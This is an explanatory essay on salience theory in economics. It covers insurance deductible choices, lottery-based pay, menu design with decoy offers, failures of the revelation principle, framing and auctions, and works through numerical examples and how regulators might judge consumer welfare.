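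*The Nature of Risk Preferences* (Barseghyan, Molinari and colleagues, 2013) studied the choices of 4,170 American households that bought car and home insurance from the same company. On average, home cover cost $679 a year with a $500 deductible and $605 with a $1,000 deductible. The extra $74 saves $500 if there is a claim, so it is worth paying only if the risk of a claim is at least 14.8%. The average risk was 8.4%, which makes the lower deductible worth about $42.

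Bordalo and colleagues explain such choices by treating the premium and the deductible as two attributes, like price and quality. Each deductible is a third away from the average of the two deductibles, while each premium is only 6% away from the average premium, so the deductible stands out. This predicts the direction of the mistake, but at δ = 0.7 the buyer would pay at most $60 for the lower deductible. She would pay $74 only if δ were below about 0.57.

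In the 2012 theory, the buyer compares the plans state by state instead. The home plan with the $500 deductible costs $1,179 in total if there is a claim and $679 if there is none, while the plan with the $1,000 deductible costs $1,605 or $605. The next table applies this comparison to all three types of cover, using average prices and risks from Barseghyan and colleagues' 2011 draft. The buyer takes the $500 deductible if her decision weight on a claim exceeds the break-even risk. The rank-based column uses δ = 0.7, and the smooth column uses the example function with a = 0.1.

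| Cover | Extra premium for the $500 deductible | Actual risk | Break-even risk | Rank-based weight | Smooth weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, collision | $41 | 6.9% | 8.2% | 9.6% | 12.7% |
| Car, other damage | $23 | 2.1% | 4.6% | 3.0% | 5.1% |
| Home | $74 | 8.4% | 14.8% | 11.6% | 19.6% |

In the smooth version, she takes the $500 deductible in all three cases and would not pay more to cut it to $250. Her choice matches the most popular one for every type of cover, which is a better fit than one might expect from a function that nobody designed for insurance. But the calculation uses averages, and the result depends on the function. If weights are proportional to π × δ^(−σ), she takes the $1,000 deductible every time.

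### Probability weighting and loss aversion

Barseghyan and colleagues favour a different explanation, that households overweight the chance of a claim. They estimated this overweighting from what households paid, without assuming any particular weighting curve. Households treated a 2% risk as about 8%, a 5% risk as 11% and a 10% risk as 16%. Ordinary risk aversion played a smaller part.

Loss aversion alone doesn't produce this pattern. In prospect theory's original form it has no effect, because every outcome of an insurance choice is a loss. In a later form, people feel a loss relative to what they expected, and a risk μ is treated as

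μ + Λ × μ × (1 − μ),

where Λ measures the strength of loss aversion. Turning 2% into 8% takes a Λ of about 3, but turning 10% into 16% takes only about 0.7. No single value fits both. Salience in the rank-based version fails for a similar reason, since one value of δ multiplies the odds of any claim by the same factor, and the estimates need a much larger factor for rare claims.

Barseghyan and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates can't distinguish probability weighting from simple mistakes about risk, and they did not test salience theory. An insurer could test the theory by adding the same fee to every premium. If both home premiums rose by $500, the smooth weight on a claim would rise from 19.6% to about 24%, making the low deductible more attractive. A probability weighting curve gives a claim the same weight whatever the premium.

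Salience theory also predicts that buyers sometimes make the opposite mistake. Suppose a claim is 90% likely and the buyer can choose between two plans. One has a $190 premium and a $400 deductible, and the other has a $100 premium and a $500 deductible. Both cost $550 on average, but the premiums differ by a much larger percentage than the deductibles, so the buyer takes the plan with the lower premium. Bordalo and colleagues connect this to evidence that older Americans put too much weight on premiums when choosing prescription drug coverage, where expenses are small and frequent.

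The preference for low deductibles may not be universal either. In the health insurance experiment *Do People Have a Bias for Low-Deductible Insurance?*, only slightly more than half of participants chose a low-deductible plan even when it was best for them. Where the preference does appear, it has other possible explanations. *Subjective Complexity Under Uncertainty* (2020) derives it from caution among people with a limited capacity to think through what might happen.

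An insurer would design different policies depending on which explanation is right. *Optimal Insurance with Rank-Dependent Utility and Increasing Indemnities* (2015) describes earlier work in which the best contract for buyers with the usual weighting curve covers small losses as well as large losses above a deductible. For buyers who respond to contrast, the insurer would make the deductibles look far apart and the premiums close together. Competition may not protect these buyers, since *Limited Attention and the Demand for Health Insurance* (Fels, 2020) finds that the bias in its model survives in a competitive market, though selling cover in separate parts and standardising plans can reduce it. American insurers have less freedom than these models assume, because state regulators must approve their pricing rules.

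### Paying workers with lottery tickets

An employer could use the same overweighting to save on wages. Suppose a worker finds the effort of a task as bad as losing $10, and the employer can see whether she has done it. A standard worker with linear utility needs $10 on average, whether as a wage or a prize draw. A salient thinker compares doing the task with not doing it, and winning a large prize stands out more to her than having worked for nothing. In the rank-based version at δ = 0.7, she will do the task for a 1% chance of $703, which costs the employer $7.03 on average.

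The employer's saving depends heavily on the model and its parameters. In the smooth version with the example function, the draw costs $5.15 on average if a = 10 and $9.90 if a = 0.1. Under Tversky and Kahneman's median parameters, a 1% chance of about $270 is worth as much as a sure $10, so the employer would pay $2.70 on average.

A likely prize has the opposite effect. If the worker has an 80% chance of winning, the prize is small and getting nothing stands out. The rank-based worker then needs $13.57 for winning, or $10.86 on average, so a plain wage is cheaper. What she compares also matters. If she compares the 1% draw directly with a $10 wage and a is 0.1, getting nothing instead of $10 stands out. The draw must then pay more than $14 on average, so an employer who wants to use a prize draw shouldn't offer the wage as an alternative.

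Penalties work the same way. Suppose shirking saves the worker $10 of effort but carries a 1% chance of a fine. Deterring a standard worker takes a fine of at least $1,000, but $703 is enough for the rank-based salient thinker, because being caught stands out to her. A likely, small fine deters her less than it would a standard worker. But workers may be unable to pay rare, heavy fines, and if inspectors make mistakes, an honest worker will overweight the chance of being fined wrongly and demand higher pay.

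The evidence from labour markets is indirect. Dertwinkel-Kalt and Köster cite arguments from two studies that workers accept lower average wages in occupations where a few people earn far more than the rest. They also cite research by Wayne Grove, Michael Jetter and Kerry Papps, who found that the highly skewed earnings of professional tennis attract junior players to the sport. This evidence concerns people's choice of career rather than how hard they work in a job, and many of them may have overestimated their talent. Mazar and colleagues' shoppers preferred a chance of a free purchase to a sure discount, but didn't have to work for either. A direct test would offer some workers a wage and others a draw with the same average cost, and measure how much work each group did.

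### When the employer can't see effort

Employers often can't see effort, only results, which depend partly on luck. Economists call this problem hidden effort, or moral hazard, and nobody appears to have published a salience-based model of it. None of the works citing Dertwinkel-Kalt and Köster's paper up to 2026 has the subject in its title. In their 2021 review, Bordalo and colleagues suggest applications in finance, industrial organisation, advertising and politics, but not in pay.

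A small example shows why such a model is hard to build. Suppose a worker earns a bonus if she makes a sale, and effort that costs her $10 raises her chance of making it from 40% to 60%. A standard worker with linear utility makes the effort if the bonus is at least $50, since 0.2 × $50 = $10.

A salient thinker treats working and shirking as two gambles and compares them state by state, so she needs a view about what would have happened if she had shirked. One possibility is that anyone who would have sold without effort would also have sold with it. Effort then produces a sale that would not otherwise happen in 20% of cases, and those cases stand out to her. With a = 10 and δ = 0.7, the rank-based worker makes the effort for a bonus of about $34.

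If her luck when working is instead independent of her luck when shirking, there is a 16% chance that she would fail if she worked but succeed if she shirked. That state is the most salient, so the bonus must rise to about $67. The employer's costs roughly double because of how the two outcomes are correlated, which nobody can observe since each worker either works or shirks.

The experiments on correlated gambles add to the problem, because the effect that separates the $34 bonus from the $67 one did not appear when the display was held fixed. A model that measured contrast against the other option's average payoff would avoid this problem, but someone would have to develop it and test it on people doing actual work.

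## Why menus and private information are hard

As with hidden effort, nobody appears to have published a general solution for salient thinkers who privately know what a good is worth to them. Gan's Proposition 6 covers a single buyer whose value v the seller knows. *Price signaling* combines salient thinkers with private information, but that information is the seller's knowledge of the product's quality. A high price can signal good quality, though it may also draw attention to the price.

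When the buyer knows more than the seller, the usual method for finding his best offers breaks down. (The calculations for salient thinkers below are original.)

### The standard argument

*Complex Menus in Discriminatory Pricing* (2026) sets out the usual two steps. The revelation principle lets the seller consider only direct mechanisms, in which the buyer reports her value truthfully. Under the taxation principle, a direct mechanism is equivalent to a menu of offers from which she picks her favourite. With one good and a standard buyer, this leads to a posted price. With two goods, as *Searchable Menus* (2026) points out, the best menu may have infinitely many options, so menus can be hard to design even without salience.

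The argument assumes that each type of buyer attaches a fixed value to each offer. If so, the seller can remove any offer that nobody takes without changing anyone's choice. That leaves at most one offer per type, so a seller facing two types only has to search among pairs of offers.

### An offer that nobody takes

Suppose again that v is $10 or $30 with equal probability. With standard buyers, the seller's best mechanism is a posted price of $30, which earns $15 on average. Now suppose he offers two options: a 20% chance of delivery for $2.60 paid in advance, or certain delivery for $28.

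The buyers are rank-based salient thinkers with δ = 0.7 and a = 0.1. They compare each offer with the average of the other options, including walking away, which is the rule in Bordalo and colleagues' 2012 appendix. The last column shows what happens when the seller adds a third offer of certain delivery for $60.

| Offer | Value to the $10 buyer | Value to the $30 buyer | Value to the $30 buyer once the $60 offer is added |
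|---|---|---|---|
| 20% chance for $2.60 | $0.03 | $1.87 | $5.29 |
| Certain delivery for $28 | −$18 | $2 | $2 |
| Certain delivery for $60 | not offered | not offered | −$30 |

The menu works well with two offers. For the $10 buyer, certain delivery at $28 is so bad that winning the lottery stands out by comparison, and she buys the 20% chance. The $30 buyer would gain a sure $2 from certain delivery, so the lottery's possible $2.60 loss stands out to her, and she takes certain delivery. The seller earns $15.30 on average, more than any mechanism could earn from standard buyers with these values.

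Nobody would buy the good at $60, but adding that offer to the menu lowers the average that the $30 buyer compares the lottery with, from a gain of $1 to a loss of about $9. Winning now stands out to her, so she switches to the lottery. The $10 buyer still takes the lottery, so the seller's average revenue falls to $2.60. The same happens if the average includes the offer being evaluated, as it does in Bordalo and colleagues' 2021 review.

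The seller can also gain by adding an offer that the buyer won't take. Suppose he knows that her value v is $100, and offers the good at a random price that is $300 with probability 41% and $0 otherwise. The possible $200 loss stands out more than the $100 gain, so she refuses. If he also lists the good at $500, her other options are to buy nothing or to lose $400. These average to a $200 loss, so losing $200 no longer stands out. She accepts the random price, and he earns $123 on average. Without the listing, he could earn at most about $117.60 from an offer with two prices.

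There is only one type of buyer here, so a direct mechanism would contain only one offer, and she would refuse it. The revelation principle therefore fails. *Menu-dependent preferences and revelation principle* (Saran, 2011) studies this problem in general and shows that a weakened form of contraction consistency is enough for the principle to hold. In its usual form, this condition means that someone who picks an offer from a long menu will still pick it when other offers are removed. Saran also shows that the principle can fail for people who minimise their greatest possible regret.

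If the buyer sees all the offers at once, the seller can still restrict his search to menus, because any rules he sets amount to a list of things she can end up with. But he has to consider including offers that no buyer is meant to choose, and no known result limits how many of these he might need.

### Gan's solution with private values

Gan solves the one-good problem with private values for a buyer who follows prospect theory. Suppose the buyer's value v is equally likely to be anything between $0 and $100. A seller who uses a fixed price does best by posting $50, which sells half the time and earns $25 on average. According to Gan's Proposition 7, the best mechanism still sells to buyers with values above $50, but it replaces the fixed price with a random one. With Tversky and Kahneman's median curve for losses and no loss aversion, the seller charges about $78 with probability 77% and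 otherwise gives the good away. Every buyer finds this random price as acceptable as a certain price of $50, so half of them accept, and the seller earns about $30 on average.

The proof starts from any incentive-compatible mechanism. In each offer, Gan replaces the random price with one that is either zero or a single high amount and feels equally costly to the buyer. Because she keeps the good and the payment in separate mental accounts, how costly a random price feels doesn't depend on what the good is worth to her. The replacement therefore leaves every type's ranking of the offers unchanged, and the seller collects more. The remaining problem is the standard one, with the weight on delivery in place of its probability. As in the standard solution, the seller delivers for certain to every type above a cutoff and to none below it.

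For a salient thinker, the replacement does change the rankings. In the smooth version with a = 10, a buyer with v = $100 is indifferent between a posted price of $100 and paying $117.57 with probability 89%. If a buyer with v = $200 compares each with walking away, the posted price is worth $100 to her and the random price about $96, but if she compares the two directly, she prefers the random price. When weights depend on the whole menu, changing one offer's price also changes how she sees all the others, so the seller can't improve the offers one at a time.

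The seller can still profit from a single random price. With a = 10 and buyers' values spread evenly between $0 and $100, his best single offer charges about $60 with probability 87.5% and nothing otherwise. Buyers with values above about $49 accept, and he earns roughly $26.80 on average, 7% more than from the best posted price. Nobody has shown whether a menu would earn more.

Selling over time is harder still, even under prospect theory. Gan notes that a buyer might gain by combining a false report with a later change of plan, even if neither would benefit the buyer on its own.

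### What a model has to settle

The comparison rule matters most. If the buyer compares each offer only with walking away, each type again has a fixed value for each offer, and the standard argument works. The 20% chance is worth $5.29 to the $30 buyer whatever else is on the menu, so the seller can't charge more than about $24.70 for certain delivery. The menu earns about $13.65, so the seller should post $30 instead. Alós-Ferrer and Ritschel found that letting people see another lottery barely changed the prices they gave, which is some evidence for this simpler rule.

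In salience theory, the price a buyer will pay for one lottery on a menu can depend on how it is correlated with the others. Suppose a rank-based buyer with v = $30 can buy a 20% chance of the good for $2 or a 40% chance at a higher price. A standard buyer would pay up to $8 for the 40% chance. If one draw decides both lotteries, so that any number that wins the first also wins the second, a salient thinker who compares them directly will pay up to $10.36. If each lottery has its own draw, she will pay only up to $7.14, because she might miss a prize that the cheaper lottery would have given her. The seller would therefore choose the single draw, but the correlation experiments that held the display fixed give him little reason to expect the extra $3.

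Both the prices and the profit depend on the version of the weights. In the smooth version with a = 0.1, the $30 buyer would value the original lottery at $3.17 and take it. The seller could instead charge $3.70 for the 20% chance and $27.90 for certain delivery, and earn $15.80 on average. If he then added the $60 offer, the $30 buyer would switch to the lottery and the $10 buyer would buy nothing.

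A model also needs an assumption about whether the buyer foresees her own distortion. This assumption matters a great deal if the seller can present the offers in stages, as research on framing shows, but it hardly matters if they all appear at once.

### Sellers who choose the frame

*Screening With Frames* (Ostrizek and Shishkin, 2022) studies a seller who controls both the offers and the setting in which buyers see them. In the paper's main example, a low-value buyer values each unit of quality at $3 when calm and $4 under sales pressure, while a high-value buyer values it at $5 and $6, respectively. Making a product of quality q costs q²/2. If the seller shows a single menu under pressure, his best choice is to offer quality 2 for $8 and quality 6 for $32. His total profit from one buyer of each type is then $20.

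He can do better with three stages:

1. Under pressure, the buyer can take quality 6 for $36, leave, or ask to see more.
2. If she asks to see more, she gets a calm moment in which to go on or leave.
3. If she goes on, she chooses under pressure between quality 3 for $9 and quality 9 for $45.

The high-value buyer would like quality 3 for $9, but she foresees that she would pick quality 9 at the last stage, because she is indifferent there and the example settles ties in the seller's favour. In the calm moment, quality 9 is worth exactly its $45 price to her, so she would leave. Asking to see more therefore gets her nothing, and she pays $36 at the start. The low-value buyer goes through all three stages and buys quality 3. Nobody buys quality 9, and the seller's profit rises to $22.50.

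A naive buyer does even worse. The seller can lure her with one offer and sell her another, which brings his profit in the example to $26. Ostrizek and Shishkin prove that three stages and two frames are enough for any finite number of types if the range of possible contracts is large enough.

A shop whose customers fit salience theory could try something similar by changing which products are on display at each stage. But Ostrizek and Shishkin's proof doesn't carry over directly, because their seller chooses the frame separately from the offers, and the high frame raises every buyer's valuation. In salience theory the offers are the frame, and a new offer can move two buyers' valuations in opposite directions, as the $60 offer did in the smooth version.

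Salant and Siegel (2018), in *Contracts with Framing*, let buyers return a product once the framing wears off. Framing can then change which product a buyer picks, but it can't make her keep one priced above its value to her. European Union law gives people 14 days to return online purchases for any reason. This right would defeat the random price for a single good, since a buyer who had to pay $117.57 for a $100 good would return it. Decoys would still work. Ostrizek and Shishkin find that with a right of return, the seller in their model can no longer exaggerate a product's value but can still stop high-value buyers from profiting from their private information.

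### Buyers with other attitudes to risk

Chawla, Goldner and colleagues (2018), in *Revenue Maximization with an Uncertainty-Averse Buyer*, study a buyer who gives any uncertain gain less weight than its probability. In their example, the buyer gives a chance x a weight of x². If values are spread evenly between $0 and $100, a posted price of $50 earns $25 on average. If the seller also offers a 50% chance to buy for $37.50, buyers with values between $37.50 and about $54 take the lottery, while those with higher values still pay $50 to avoid the uncertainty. Average revenue rises to about $26.04.

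They prove that some menu consisting only of such two-outcome lotteries is optimal. They can't give a general formula for it, because revenue is no longer a linear function of the delivery probabilities. But they do show that the posted price always earns at least a fraction β of the best possible revenue, where β is the largest value of (1 − x) times the weight on x. For the weight x², β is only about 15%, though in the example the posted price earns 96% as much as the menu.

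A guarantee of this kind would be useful when the buyer is a salient thinker, because the seller wouldn't need to know exactly how the buyer distorts probabilities, and estimates of δ and a are poor. The existing proof doesn't cover salient thinkers, because it assumes that the buyer never overweights an uncertain gain, and salient thinkers often do.

*Optimal Auctions* (Gershkov, Moldovanu and colleagues, 2021) solves the problem for buyers with constant risk aversion. Adding the same sum to every payoff, or multiplying every payoff by the same positive number, doesn't change these buyers' choices. The best mechanism insures them fully. When there is only one buyer, a buyer with a middling value receives the good at random and is compensated if they don't get it, while a buyer with a high value gets it for certain.

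Salient thinkers don't fit this description, since raising every payoff by the same amount can make them accept a gamble they would otherwise refuse. A seller who fully insured them would also give up the extra money they pay for a small chance of a large gain. The limits on revenue that Gershkov and colleagues derive are a more promising part of the method. These limits depend only on the premium a buyer demands for particular two-outcome lotteries as the gain from misreporting her value becomes tiny. Salience theory's predictions are also clearest for choices between a sure amount and a two-outcome lottery.

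Risk-loving buyers resemble salient thinkers more closely. Nikolova, Pountourakis and Yang (2018), in *Optimal Mechanism Design with Risk-loving Agents*, find that a single random price is optimal for one buyer with exponential utility if payments are capped. Without a cap, revenue has no limit. The result fails for other convex utility functions. A likely reason is that, with exponential utility, buyers who are sure of getting the good all rank random prices the same way, however much they value the good. Gan's proof also relies on this property, which salience theory lacks.

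Balzer and Young (2025), in *Mechanism Design with Endogenous Perception*, let the mechanism affect how the buyer perceives her value. She makes an effort to judge it correctly if the loss from a mistake would be large enough. They keep direct mechanisms by having her report the value she perceives, and add a constraint that describes when she makes this effort. One could treat salience similarly, by requiring that buyers' perceptions be the ones the menu produces. But the buyer in their model has a single perceived value that applies to every offer. A salient thinker may overrate one offer and underrate another on the same menu, so the seller would have to account for her perception of each offer separately.

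### Auctions

In an auction, a bidder faces uncertainty about her rivals even if the rules involve no chance. *Mechanism Design for Cumulative Prospect Theoretic Agents* (Phade and Anantharam, 2021) shows that the revelation principle can then fail under prospect theory, although nobody's preferences depend on unchosen offers. This can happen when a bidder randomises between two messages she likes equally. A direct mechanism would do the randomising for her, and she may value the combined lottery differently from either message. Phade and Anantharam restore a form of the principle by having a mediator send each player a private random message before she reports.

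Whitmeyer (2026) points out in *Principal Revelations of the Revelation Principle* that, even where the standard revelation principle holds, it reproduces one equilibrium of the original mechanism but doesn't rule out additional equilibria in the direct mechanism.

Some auctions are still easy to analyse for salient thinkers. In a sealed-bid second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. A bidder who knows her value v does at least as well by bidding v as by bidding anything else, whatever her rivals do. No weighting of the states can reverse that, so a salient thinker who compares v with any other bid state by state also bids v.

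In a first-price auction, the winner pays her own bid. Bidding slightly more sometimes wins her a good she would otherwise have lost, and otherwise only makes winning a little more expensive. The difference between winning and losing is far more salient than the small increase in price, so she bids more than a standard bidder would. With two rank-based bidders, δ = 0.7 and values spread evenly between $0 and $100, each bids about 59% of her value, while a standard bidder would bid half. The seller earns about $39 on average, compared with $33 from the second-price auction.

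*Selling to Wishful Thinkers* (Chan and Kovach, 2023) finds the opposite for bidders who believe their rivals probably have low values. These bidders bid too little in first-price auctions because they overestimate their chance of winning. The best auction for them is a form of "sad-loser" auction, in which the losers pay and the winner gets the good free. Nikolova and colleagues reach a similar design for several risk-loving bidders.

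### Which values should count?

A regulator judging these mechanisms has to decide whether to use the buyer's distorted values or her undistorted ones. The choice matters for the menu that offers a 20% chance of delivery for $2.60 and certain delivery for $28. The $10 buyer gains three cents from the lottery by her distorted valuation, but loses 60 cents on average at the true probabilities. The $30 buyer gains $2, whereas a posted price of $30 would have left her with nothing. Counting the seller's revenue, the menu creates $16 of value per buyer on average, against $15 from the posted price, though partly at the $10 buyer's expense.

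Salant and Siegel use undistorted preferences because, they argue, a frame doesn't change what a product is worth to a buyer and its effect doesn't last. Gan also considers a regulator who treats probability weighting as an authentic preference that deserves respect, but argues that even this regulator might want to stop sellers from exploiting naive buyers.

The distorted standard is especially awkward under salience theory because the buyer's values change with the menu. Suppose a regulator is considering a ban on the $60 offer. The lottery is worth $5.29 to the $30 buyer before the ban and $1.87 after it, while her undistorted value is $3.40 in both cases. By the undistorted measure, the $60 offer helps her, raising her gain from $2 to $3.40. But with the offer available, she gets the good only 20% of the time, and the total value created falls from $16 to $4 per buyer.

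The undistorted standard is therefore more workable, although it treats every departure from expected value as a mistake if the buyer's utility is linear. Someone who enjoys a long shot would reasonably object. Removing a distortion also doesn't always help the people who have it. In one of Balzer and Young's applications, inattentive buyers fall for hype and buy a product regardless of what it is worth to them. Some hype can leave buyers better off because it leads to more worthwhile purchases, and the seller can't take all the gains without risking that buyers will start paying attention.
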